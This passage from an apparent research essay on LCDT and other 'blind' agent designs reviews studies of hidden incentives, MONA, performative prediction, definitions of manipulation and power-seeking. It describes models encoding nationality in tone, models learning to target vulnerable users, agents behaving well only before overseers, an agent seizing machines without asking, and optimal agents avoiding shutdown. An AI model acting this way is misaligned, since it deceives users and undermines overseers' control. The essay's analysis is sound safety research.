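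LCDT leaves a lot of room for selection because it makes the agent indifferent between many options. Take an agent that can open its reports to a manager in a calm or an alarming tone. If the tone matters only through the manager's decision, both openings score the same, and a default setting breaks the tie. The developers run many copies with different defaults, and after each round they reproduce the copies in proportion to how many of their projects the manager approved. Suppose the manager approves 60 per cent of projects with alarming reports and 40 per cent of those with calm ones. If half the copies start with the alarming default, that share rises to 60 per cent after one round, 88 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten, even though no copy ever chose its tone to affect the manager.

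This is consistent with the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which applies to whichever decision the graph describes. No path runs from a single copy's choice of tone through the manager's decision to utility, but the process that decides which copies to keep does have such a path, because it uses real approvals. Every label can be correct here, although training can also favour agents that mislabel people.

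### Two tests for hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the main early experiment on this kind of influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs, as when a recommender makes its users easier to predict. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if it exists but the system does not act on it.

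Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner will almost certainly act on the incentive if it can detect it. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best guess for each is 0. However, any guess above 0.5 for the second number removes all the variation in the first number on the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing 0 for both gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Guessing just over 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that number from 1 to 1.25 in the current round, but lowers the error on the first number from 1 to 0 in the next.

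The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Reward this round | Cooperated last round | Defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate now | 0 | −1 |
| Defect now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward, but a learner that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the learners to maximise only the present reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. A learner that cooperates fails the test because it gives up present reward to increase its future reward.

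Ordinary learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of meta-learning, a second learning process that adjusts the first. They mainly used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still updated itself by the same rule, with the same errors or rewards, but many now failed, especially in large populations (the sizes were 10, 100 and 1,000) with short intervals between replacements.

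The second test shows why. Defecting always looks better within a round, but the outer loop compares learners with one another. After a few rounds, steady cooperators are earning 0 and steady defectors −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperators. A larger population makes it more likely that some learner will start cooperating steadily, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to spread that behaviour. Cooperation also emerged without population-based training, under an outer loop that maximised total reward over each interval, but only when the interval was longer than one round.

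As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves the learners between separate copies of the environment. When a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the cooperator no longer outperforms its rivals. Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners. The main exception was populations of ten with replacement after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

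Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news site, where the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner but also made users' interests and the mix of users shift faster. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that weak learners couldn't exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues think swapping failed because the users in different copies drifted apart, so the best behaviour in one copy was no longer the best in another. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect each other, which would be a further problem with real users.

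None of these learners used LCDT. They were short-sighted and had no model of other agents from which to cut causal links. But both designs keep an incentive out of the agent's own calculation, and the experiment shows that the incentive can still affect a process that selects agents by their results.

### Evidence from language models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of these tests with language models, though developers now use the same kind of outer loop. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), Xu, Petrenko and colleagues trained eight copies of a language model in parallel, replacing the weights of copies that fell far behind with those of better ones. On four benchmarks of reasoning and tool use, this beat eight independent training runs with the same computing budget. The tasks came from fixed sets, so a model couldn't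 make later tasks easier by how it handled earlier ones, but a model that learned from continuing contact with users might be able to. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites laboratory evidence that people change how they write prompts as they use a model, and become less willing to use it after seeing it make mistakes.

The closest evidence comes from another experiment with MONA, the short-sighted training method of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues. A language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant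 than for an English one. The model didn't learn to do this with MONA, where another model judged the rewritten text without seeing the loan decision.

The researchers then scored the rewritten text differently, by giving it to a frozen model (one that was no longer learning) and using the result of that model's loan decision as the score. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model's decisions changed with it. The model was still training only on the score for its current step, but that score now depended on how another system reacted, so training rewarded text that influenced the reaction. A blind agent could learn to do the same if its developers trained it on what people actually decided.

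*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines how much MONA depends on its overseer. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original results, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA and a perfect overseer. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with learned approximations. With the best of these, the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with the perfect overseer. Heath's training runs were very short, so the agent may have learned too little to cheat.

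Other studies show that training can teach models to influence people when the incentive to do so is obvious. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, rewarded language models for good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate those users. When only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with the rest.

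Influence can also build up through training data. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) considers a model whose better answers also tend to contain a bias, such as promoting a brand. Raters prefer those answers for their quality, but the data doesn't record why, so further training can reinforce the bias too. However, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that traits rarely grew stronger when models were trained repeatedly on text from earlier versions. It still considers it plausible that training on people's preferences could strengthen such traits.

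Selection can produce influence that no agent planned, but nobody has measured how strongly selection would affect a blind agent built on a language model.

### Correlations with no arrow to cut

An outer loop isn't always necessary. Krueger and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma without one, using Q-learning, which keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action. The learner considered only the present reward. It took the action with the higher average, except on one step in ten, when it chose at random. In 10 of 30 runs it settled into cooperating most of the time, and the same failure occurred in much longer runs of 50,000 steps.

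This happened because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too. As a rough illustration, suppose the learner mostly cooperated for half of its history and mostly defected for the other half, with the same share of random moves in each. Its average recorded reward would be about −0.10 for cooperating and −0.41 for defecting, so cooperating would look better, even though defecting would have earned 0.5 more in any given round. The result depended on a contrived start, which included a false memory of a bad result from defecting. Without it, the learners always defected. Context swapping prevented the failure in every run.

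LCDT's defenders say that an agent can learn such correlations and still ignore them when choosing. That works for software that calculates its scores from a causal graph. Q-learning stores only an average score for each action, and that average already mixes the action's effects with whatever tends to accompany it, so there is no causal arrow to cut. A neural network that had learned to approximate LCDT might contain similar averages.

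### The goalkeeper and the prior

An LCDT agent's prior over its own action can also bring other people's expectations back into its calculation. In Holtman's football example, the agent shoots better to the left. Under a sensible prior, the agent usually shoots left, so the goalkeeper in the altered model expects this and moves that way. The agent may then do best by shooting right.

Shimi pointed out a mistake in the example. The goalkeeper has to move before seeing the shot, so the shot has no effect on the goalkeeper's decision. LCDT therefore has no arrow to cut, so it doesn't use its prior and makes the same choice as causal decision theory. Holtman agreed and said the example needed a repeated game in which the goalkeeper learns from earlier shots.

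In one such version, with invented numbers, the agent chooses one corner for a long series of shots, and the goalkeeper learns to go to that corner 80 per cent of the time. A shot to the left scores with probability 0.5 if the goalkeeper goes left and 0.9 otherwise. A shot to the right scores with probability 0.3 if the goalkeeper goes right and 0.7 otherwise.

| Model the agent uses | Score for left | Score for right | Choice | Real scoring rate |
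|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.58 | 0.38 | Left | 0.58 |
| LCDT, prior certain of left | 0.58 | 0.62 | Right | 0.38 |
| LCDT, even prior | 0.70 | 0.50 | Left | 0.58 |

If the prior is certain of left, the agent tries to surprise the goalkeeper because its model assumes the goalkeeper will never adjust. The real goalkeeper does adjust, so the attempt fails. Holtman suggested a random prior, which removes the apparent benefit of doing something unexpected and, in this example, restores the better choice. But a random prior describes the agent's real behaviour badly, so it can make the agent's other predictions about people less accurate.

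### A reward from outside

Another commenter on LCDT described how an outsider could steer the agent by running 1,000 simulated copies of it and rewarding each copy that takes a certain action. A simple program checks the action and gives the reward. The program isn't an agent, so LCDT doesn't cut any arrow between the action and the reward.

Whether this works depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to be in a simulation. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for approving a payment in a simulation and −50 for approving one in the real world. If it thinks it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 copies or the original, approving has an expected value of (1,000 − 50) / 1,001, or about 0.95, so it approves. The real agent then makes a real payment, although nobody has given it any real reward.

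LCDT's main advantage in (N,M)-Deception is that the agent defects openly instead of waiting until nobody is checking. The same trick could undo this advantage if an outsider rewarded simulated copies of the agent for cooperating whenever an overseer was present. The real agent might then behave well in front of its overseer, as a deceptive agent would.

The commenter suggested giving the agent better beliefs, which here would mean assigning very little probability to such simulations. Some trained models may already do so. Labelling the reward program as part of the outsider would also close the route. But by that standard, a vending machine would be part of the company that owns it, and an LCDT agent would see no reason to put a coin in.

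### Predictions that people make true

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys work on predictions that change what they predict, the problem that counterfactual oracles were meant to avoid. Credit scores are an example. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* discusses the criticism that labelling someone a credit risk makes them more likely to become insolvent, because it makes borrowing more expensive for them.

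Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores the problem in a story about a powerful prediction machine. John Maxwell's reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic* (2019), suggests that the machine's model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic as just another object that makes accurate predictions. If the machine doesn't recognise that object as itself, it can't plan to make its own predictions come true.

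A forecaster with no such plan can still end up making a self-fulfilling prediction. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, publishing a forecast of 6 raises a company's profit to 7.8. If developers retrain the forecasting system on that result, it publishes 7.8, and profit rises again. Further retraining moves the forecast towards the self-fulfilling value of 10.5, where retraining changes nothing. Each retraining only corrects the system's last error, which its own forecast helped to cause.

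When several forecasts would each be accurate if announced, selection can also influence which one is kept. For example, a bank might have a 90 per cent chance of surviving if a forecaster announces those odds. If the forecaster instead announces a 99 per cent chance of failure, customers withdraw their money and the bank does fail with that probability. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected squared error is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second. Developers who keep the forecasters with the smallest errors will therefore keep the ones that cause bank runs.

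*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains that this is a general feature of the usual scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities when forecasts have no effect but also give higher expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain. Hudson lists several ways a system might come to exploit this without being directly trained to, including economic competition and selection between models, for which Hudson cites the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. A system trained only on historical data might also start to use its influence once it has information that people are reading its forecasts.

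Hudson proposes scoring two or more forecasters on how much better each does than the others. If a bank run makes the outcome easier to predict, it helps them all equally, so their relative scores don't change. Hudson proves that this removes the incentive to influence a decision-maker who asks what would happen under each available action. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In small experiments, training on this score also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster and more fully than taking away the incentive for it.

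Without a remedy like this, checking how accurate the predictions are may not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of whether the stated probabilities match what happens. Some of these predictions pass perfectly even though they explain none of the variation in the outcomes.

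### Whether the agent would notice

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies when an agent discovers a gap in its model. The agent assigns probabilities to several possible causal models, chooses the best action given those probabilities, and updates them according to what it sees. The paper calls a set of beliefs and an action a steady state if the action is best given the beliefs and its results don't change them, whether or not the beliefs are true.

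In one of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun rises each day, as their model predicts. They could discover their mistake only by skipping the ritual, but their model predicts that this would be a disaster. In the other example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. People start breeding cobras to collect the bounty, some escape, and the number of snakes rises. The governor's model predicted that the number would fall, so he has to revise it.

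A habit that comes from selection is likely to resemble the ritual. After ten rounds of selection in the earlier example, 98 per cent of the copies write alarming reports, and the manager approves about 60 per cent of their projects. A model with no link between tone and approval contains only the fact that this manager approves about 60 per cent of projects, which is correct for the reports the manager receives. To discover that tone affects approval, a copy would need to compare calm and alarming reports, which it can't do if it always writes in the same tone.

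Evidence against a false model doesn't always lead to the truth either. In a third example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent believes that one of two options works 75 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both work 50 per cent of the time. Whichever option the agent tries, it sees a success rate of 50 per cent and concludes that the other must be the better one, so it switches forever. The football agent could also keep switching if it updated its prior after each series of shots, because it shoots right when its prior is certain of left, and vice versa.

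Trying new actions would help, but an agent that is sure its models cover every possibility sees little reason to look beyond them. Halpern and colleagues therefore describe an agent that allows for surprises. It scores an action *a* as

ξ(a) · v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (the usual value of *a*),

where ξ(a) is the probability that the action reveals something none of the agent's models can explain, and v\* is the agent's guess at what such a discovery would be worth. They note that novelty becomes attractive only when the familiar options are poor. A habit that survived selection did so because it gets good results, so such an agent may have little reason to try anything else.

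*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a related trap, in which an agent wrongly expects an action to turn out badly, never takes it, and so never gets the feedback that would correct the mistake. Designers can partly remedy this by making the agent take every action occasionally. But Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents acted at random on one step in ten, and a third of them still settled on the wrong behaviour.

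An ordinary agent that learned how its tone affects the manager's decision could start choosing its tone to influence that decision. An LCDT agent would add the link to its model but, provided that the manager's decision has the right label, cut it when choosing a tone. It would gain no motive to manipulate the manager, but also no reason to drop the alarming tone, since both tones would still score the same. The developers would have to find the habit themselves, for instance by assigning the tone of each report at random and comparing how often the manager approves with each tone.

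## Influence without a motive, and whether it counts as manipulation

The LCDT agent that writes alarming reports has no motive to alarm the manager, but it also has no motive to stop. This indifference may be more dangerous than any of the loopholes, because it doesn't depend on a mislabelled person, a subagent or a gap in the agent's model. A blind agent can work exactly as designed and still harm people, because nothing in its scoring favours avoiding the harm.

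### Indifference and avoidance

A blind agent is like a driver who doesn't care whether pedestrians get splashed. Such a driver has no wish to splash them but may still drive through every puddle, while one who wants to keep them dry will slow down. Farquhar and colleagues describe agents with path-specific objectives in much the same terms.

This indifference lies behind Collman's objection, under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, that an LCDT agent would accept any harm that comes about through people's decisions in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse could save a few pence in computing costs by sending out the staff rota at midnight, but half the staff would quit as a result. An ordinary agent wouldn't do this, even if it didn't care about the staff, because it would predict that they would leave and count the lost output. An LCDT agent treats their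 decision to stay or quit as settled, so it saves the few pence. It has no reason to manipulate the staff into staying, but it also has no reason to treat them well enough that they stay.

The same goes for the agent's own future, as in Collman's example of an agent that deletes itself to free up disk space. Collman later noticed that this result depends on how someone draws the graph. The same computer can be drawn in two ways. If an arrow runs straight from deletion to free memory, deletion looks like a gain, so the agent deletes itself. If the arrow passes through the memory that the future self takes up, and the cut treats that memory as fixed, deletion achieves nothing and the agent has no reason to do it.

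Hubinger replies that such faults would show up in training. That is reasonable for an agent that vanishes from the disk, but less reassuring for a slow change in what people believe or want. Such a change may take months to appear, and perhaps nobody will connect it with the agent.

Designers could instead try to make the agent avoid influencing people. Carroll and colleagues discuss ways to measure harm for this purpose. The simplest measure compares people with how they were at the start, but people change anyway, and many changes are good, as when a news service keeps its readers informed. A better measure compares them with how they would have changed without the system. Penalties based on either measure would work only on an agent that considers its influence on people, and a penalty based on people's starting point would also give that agent a motive to steer them, for example by changing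 a user's mind back after a friend had changed it.

### Stability

A blind agent has no motive to avoid harming people, so its safety depends on how easily it could harm them by accident. This is why Farquhar and colleagues require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet.

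They also compare it to two ways of protecting a folder of code from deletion. Requiring users to type "delete" and the folder's name prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a secret password prevents both. Path-specific objectives suit things that are protected only against accidents, because these objectives remove the agent's motive to influence those things deliberately but rely on the things being stable enough to withstand accidental influence.

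Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already face influences pulling in many directions and can still think for themselves. Software that computes a reward may also be stable if designers can isolate it from everything else. As a counterexample, they point out that the content a user finds most interesting, given their present views, might also be the content that would radicalise them. A recommender designed only to interest this user would then radicalise them as a side effect.

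A single example can show that something is unstable, but stability is much harder to establish. If deliberate action can harm a person's beliefs, then some sequence of actions harms them, and an agent with no such aim could take the same actions by chance. Designers therefore need evidence about how the agent will behave in practice, and stability will be a matter of degree. According to Farquhar and colleagues, several earlier methods assume stability without acknowledging it, including Olah and Taylor's rule and the frozen model of a user's preferences. LCDT needs a version of the same assumption for people's decisions.

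The comparison to a puzzle box may also be too reassuring. An agent that searches hard for high-scoring actions does not try actions at random, and the actions that score best may be the ones with the strongest side effects.

### The recommendation experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested a path-specific objective on a simulated website, adapted from one Krueger and colleagues had used to study hidden incentives. It had 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each of 2,000 steps, small neural networks chose articles for a sample of users. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users became slightly more interested in the topic they had just seen. The networks learned from the clicks, and every 10 steps copies of the best networks replaced the worst. Networks that had made their users more predictable therefore tended to survive.

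The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and changed how they scored the networks for replacement. They tried three versions of the path-specific objective, which differed in what they assumed about preferences:

- Preferences stay as they were at the start.
- Preferences develop as they would if the site recommended articles at random.
- Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step.

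They compared these with ordinary training, context swapping (moving networks between separate copies of the site) and random recommendations. They ran the experiment with 100 random seeds.

All three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, while losing little accuracy and adding less than 15 per cent to training time. The version based on random recommendations did marginally better than the other two. The researchers had not labelled loyalty as delicate and, as they wanted, none of the versions noticeably changed how fast it shifted. Context swapping slowed learning at first, which made it look effective, but it eventually made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted more.

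No version stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. This is because users in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics.

In a simplified example, a user's interest is split between political commentary, at 0.55, and cooking, at 0.45. Each video the user sees adds 0.003 to their interest in its topic, and the two figures are then rescaled to total 1. A recommender designed as if the user's interests never change will show commentary every time, because 0.55 is higher than 0.45. After 100 videos, the user's interest in commentary has risen to 0.67. The recommender did not choose commentary in order to cause that rise, and it would have chosen the same videos if the user's interests had stayed fixed. Random choices would also change the user's interests, lowering the figure for commentary to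 about 0.54 on average.

The experiment is a 2022 simulation in which the researchers assumed that exposure increases interest. It shows that a good deal of influence can remain after an incentive is removed, but not how much would remain with real people. The researchers also couldn't say whether less drift left users better off. They had no corrected reward to check the agent against, as they had in their ice cream problem, because they didn't know what good preferences would look like.

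Newer experiments with people have mostly studied deliberate influence. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) builds on a finding by Shen and colleagues that AI agents with hidden incentives can measurably change users' beliefs during everyday conversations about advice. This suggests that deliberate influence can change beliefs, but a test of stability would have to measure the change caused by a system without such an incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that researchers generally need the owner's permission to study the effects of a recommender in real use, and that owners rarely give it because the results could damage their reputation.

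### Side effects that always point the same way

Accidental effects might be tolerable if they varied at random and tended to cancel out across many people. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, explain why the effects may not cancel out. Their example is a game company whose algorithm chooses opponents for new players. It can match a beginner with a stronger player who has an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, concludes that the weapon made the difference, and buys one.

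To prevent this, designers could use the method Everitt and colleagues suggested for recommending posts. The algorithm would predict what the beginner would buy if the match had not changed their ranking of the weapons. Whether this works depends on what else the match changes.

Suppose the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy sword that is no better but costs more. Losing to either sword teaches the beginner how to use one. If the algorithm assumes the beginner still ranks the two equally, it predicts they will buy the cheaper one after either match. It gains nothing by showing off the flashy sword, so the method works.

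If the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword, losing to it makes the beginner overrate it but also teaches them how to use a mace. The algorithm then has to predict what someone would buy if they had learned about maces but still ranked the two weapons equally, and its data include no one like that. The prices in this table are invented.

| Player after the match | In the data? | Predicted spending if rankings drive purchases | Predicted spending if skills drive purchases |
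|---|---|---|---|
| Sword skills, equal ranking | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| Mace skills, mace ranked higher | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Mace skills, equal ranking | No | 5 | 20 |

Both theories fit the data perfectly. If the algorithm adopts the theory that rankings drive purchases, it predicts 5 from either match and has no incentive to promote the mace. If it adopts the theory that skills drive purchases, it predicts 20 from the mace match even with the ranking held fixed, so it keeps choosing opponents with maces, just as it would have without the safeguard.

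The trouble comes from mutual information, which means that knowing one variable helps predict another. Here, a player's skills reveal their ranking, so the algorithm can use skills as a stand-in for what it was supposed to ignore. More data may not help much, because players who fit the missing row are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm might then base its treatment of every player on what the artist did.

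A related problem remains even if the algorithm is correct in predicting that skills drive purchases. It would then choose opponents with maces because of what they teach, which its objective permits. But those matches would also consistently make beginners overrate the mace. By the test of Everitt and colleagues, the algorithm has no incentive to change the ranking, yet it would shift the ranking in one direction for thousands of players.

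One of the researchers behind the incentive theorem agreed that an agent can have side effects on a variable it has no incentive to control, especially when that variable is correlated with the agent's utility. They had added the word "instrumental" to "control incentive" to make this clearer. The response was that the danger is greater than the term "side effect" suggests, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

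### Holtman's objections

Holtman couldn't tell whether the example was meant to fault the algorithm for maximising purchases or for changing how players rank weapons. If the fault was only in maximising purchases, he said, there was no need to bring in correlation. He also thought the causal graph was incomplete. It showed the match affecting purchases only through rankings and skills, but an opponent could also win the fight and steal everything the beginner owned, forcing the beginner to buy replacements.

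More constructively, Holtman pointed out that designers can treat skills the same way as rankings. The algorithm would then predict purchases for a player whose skills and ranking are both as they were before the match, so it would no longer need the table's missing row. He acknowledged that each further variable treated this way makes the algorithm worse at maximising purchases. If designers did this with enough variables, the algorithm would do no better than choosing opponents at random.

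This deals with the correlation between skills and rankings once someone has identified it. The same problem can arise with anything else a match changes, such as a beginner's confidence or taste in weapons. Choosing opponents at random would remove the remaining incentives, but random recommendations still changed users in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation.

Holtman also defended what indifference can achieve. He imagined a site that suggests five posts in turn and loses the user as soon as they decline one. The user accepts a post about cats with probability 0.5. They accept a first post about pandas with probability 0.4, but reading it changes their opinion of pandas, so they accept every later panda post. A blind recommender ignores this change and assumes that the user accepts each panda post with probability 0.4.

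| Posts suggested | Real expected clicks | Expected clicks if opinions never change |
|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary recommender shows pandas and the blind one shows cats, so the design protects the user's opinion in this case. But the protection depends on pandas starting out less popular. If the user accepted the first panda post with probability 0.55, five panda posts would score 1.16 even with opinions held fixed, so the blind recommender would show them and change the user's opinion exactly as the ordinary one does.

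For this reason, Holtman preferred to say that these designs "suppress" an incentive instead of removing it. He added that if every post on a site tends to change people's opinions, no method of choosing posts can prevent the change. Real sites also have trouble learning a user's original opinions. They usually combine clicks from many users, which makes it hard to separate opinions held before a recommendation from those held after it. Learning from only one post per user would avoid this, but would leave much less data.

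### Whether manipulation needs intent

Whether any of this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. A useful test is the video recommender from the earlier example, which chooses videos to get clicks and assumes that the user's interests never change. It leaves the user's interest in political commentary at 0.67 instead of 0.55. The two effects to judge are the clicks and the change in interests.

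Under definitions that require intent, the change in interests is not manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. The user may well be unaware of the change, but the recommender isn't steering their interests towards anything.

The answer is less clear when researchers define intent for software. Carroll and colleagues review a definition by Ashton with four conditions: the system had alternatives, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. The recommender could have shown cooking videos, and it may be able to observe the user's interests. It may also foresee the change, if it has an accurate model that it doesn't use when choosing. The last condition is ambiguous because a stronger interest in commentary brings more real clicks,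 but the recommender's score doesn't count them. There was no intent if "benefit" refers to the score it uses to choose, but there may have been if it refers to real clicks.

Some philosophers require less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. Baron adds that the manipulator need not be aware of this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously intend this. If software can be reckless, then on Baron's view the recommender is manipulating the user into clicking, because it selects videos to get clicks and takes no account of how they affect the user.

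The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, makes carelessness the defining feature. On his account, someone acts manipulatively if they meet two conditions:

- They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so.

A manipulator in this sense would have used the same method even if that method had revealed no reasons to the person being influenced. The influence need not be hidden. In one of Klenk's examples, a marketing expert sees more and more adverts for baby products as she approaches 30. She knows exactly how the targeting works, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

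Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, renamed this the "indifference view", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. He also applied it to software, which can have an aim in the sense of a function, whether or not anyone intended the result. The function of YouTube's "watch next" feature is to keep people watching, and its choice of videos doesn't depend on whether they give people a reason to watch.

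On Klenk's view, the video recommender is manipulative in how it gets clicks, because getting clicks is its function and it ignores whether its choices reveal reasons to click. The change in viewers' interests doesn't count as manipulation, because Klenk excludes accidental influence and changing interests isn't the recommender's function. So on this view, indifference to people isn't enough to make an agent manipulative. For example, an LCDT agent that writes a misleading memo only so that a program can scan it isn't manipulating the people who happen to read it, even if it is indifferent to them.

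A functional account could still cover some influence that no agent planned. In the earlier example of the manager, alarming reports became common because developers kept the agents whose projects the manager approved. The alarming tone therefore seems to have the function of winning approval, much as a flower's colour has the function of attracting bees. If so, the tone would count as manipulation on Klenk's view, even though no agent chose it for its effect.

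The usual objection to Klenk's view is that it covers too much, since few sellers care whether an advert reveals a buyer's reasons. Klenk accepts this. He doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents deal with young children. So calling the recommender manipulative doesn't establish that it has done anything wrong. Klenk also says that the view still faces the challenge of not classifying generative AI as manipulative too broadly.

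### What depends on the definition

Defenders of blind agents can say that these designs remove the motive to manipulate, which largely answers the charge under definitions that require intent. Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, since a system with random settings could, with tiny probability, be highly manipulative. But they also give the defenders some support, because they expect much of the manipulation AI systems learn in practice to come from training incentives. Removing those incentives could therefore prevent a good deal of harm, though not all of it.

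The definition matters less to the person affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man called Jones on a crowded train, who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door so that the rival will be late for a job interview. Passengers often bump into each other by accident, but that doesn't excuse Jones. The rival would still have been late, though, if another passenger had accidentally bumped him out of the door. Intent affects how much to blame Jones, but the railway has reason to reduce both deliberate and accidental bumps.

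If software can't be blamed, the responsibility may lie with its designers. One option in the Stanford Encyclopedia is to call an algorithm manipulative when its designers took too little care to prevent it from influencing users in manipulative ways. The designers of the video recommender took some care by giving it no credit for changing the user's interests. But the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues gives them reason to expect some change anyway, so they would also need to measure how users' interests develop after launch.

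## Whether such an agent still seeks power

Manipulating people is only one way to gain power. An agent can also gather computers, energy, materials or money, which would help with almost any task. Some researchers expect capable agents to do this whatever their goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. LCDT removes the motive to acquire resources that help the agent only if a person responds to it, but not the motive to acquire resources it can use without such a response.

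### Control over people and control over things

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and gives money as an example. An LCDT agent would have little use for money, because money mostly works by changing what sellers, employees and officials decide to do, and the agent assumes that its actions can't change those decisions. A good reputation or a senior position would be of little use to it for the same reason. It would still want money for automated services, such as a cloud provider whose software starts a server when a payment clears, provided that its graph doesn't label the software an agent.

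By the path test of Everitt and colleagues, the agent can still have an incentive to acquire physical resources, such as a generator and a computer. The path from the generator to the computer to a finished calculation needn't pass through anybody's decision, so LCDT cuts no link along it. A path-specific objective also leaves this incentive in place unless the designers have labelled the equipment delicate.

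The cut can make the agent less willing to acquire things by consent. Suppose an agent in a data centre needs more machines, and can either ask the manager for them or move its work onto idle machines it can already reach. Asking helps only if it influences the manager's decision, and the LCDT agent assumes it can't, so it takes the idle machines, just as it pushed the door instead of asking somebody to open it. An ordinary agent might hold back because the manager could find out and restrict its access. The LCDT agent ignores its influence on that decision too, so rules that people enforce afterwards don't deter it, although locks and automatic penalties can.

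Control over things can also bring control over people. If an agent took over a region's only power station to run its computers, everyone else in the region would depend on the agent for electricity. An LCDT agent wouldn't take the station in order to make people dependent, but they would be dependent anyway. A subagent launched to run the station might then exploit that dependence deliberately.

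### Why optimal agents tend to keep their options open

The best-known formal argument for power-seeking comes from Turner and colleagues. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, always knows which state it is in, and always acts optimally. Each state has a reward, and a reward *n* steps away counts for γⁿ of its value, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. The power of a state *s* is

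Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in *s* now, V\*(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and the average runs over many possible reward functions.

For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, it can choose the state with the higher reward, so the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

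The theorems cover every way of reassigning any reward function's rewards among the states. Under certain symmetry conditions, an action that leads to more options is optimal for at least as many of these reassignments as an action that leads to fewer. Suppose an agent that cares only about where it ends up can finish in one of two working states or be shut down, and the rewards for the three outcomes are 0, 1 and 2. Shutdown gets the 2 in only two of the six possible assignments, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 working states and 100 different rewards, it would avoid shutdown in 99 per cent of the assignments.

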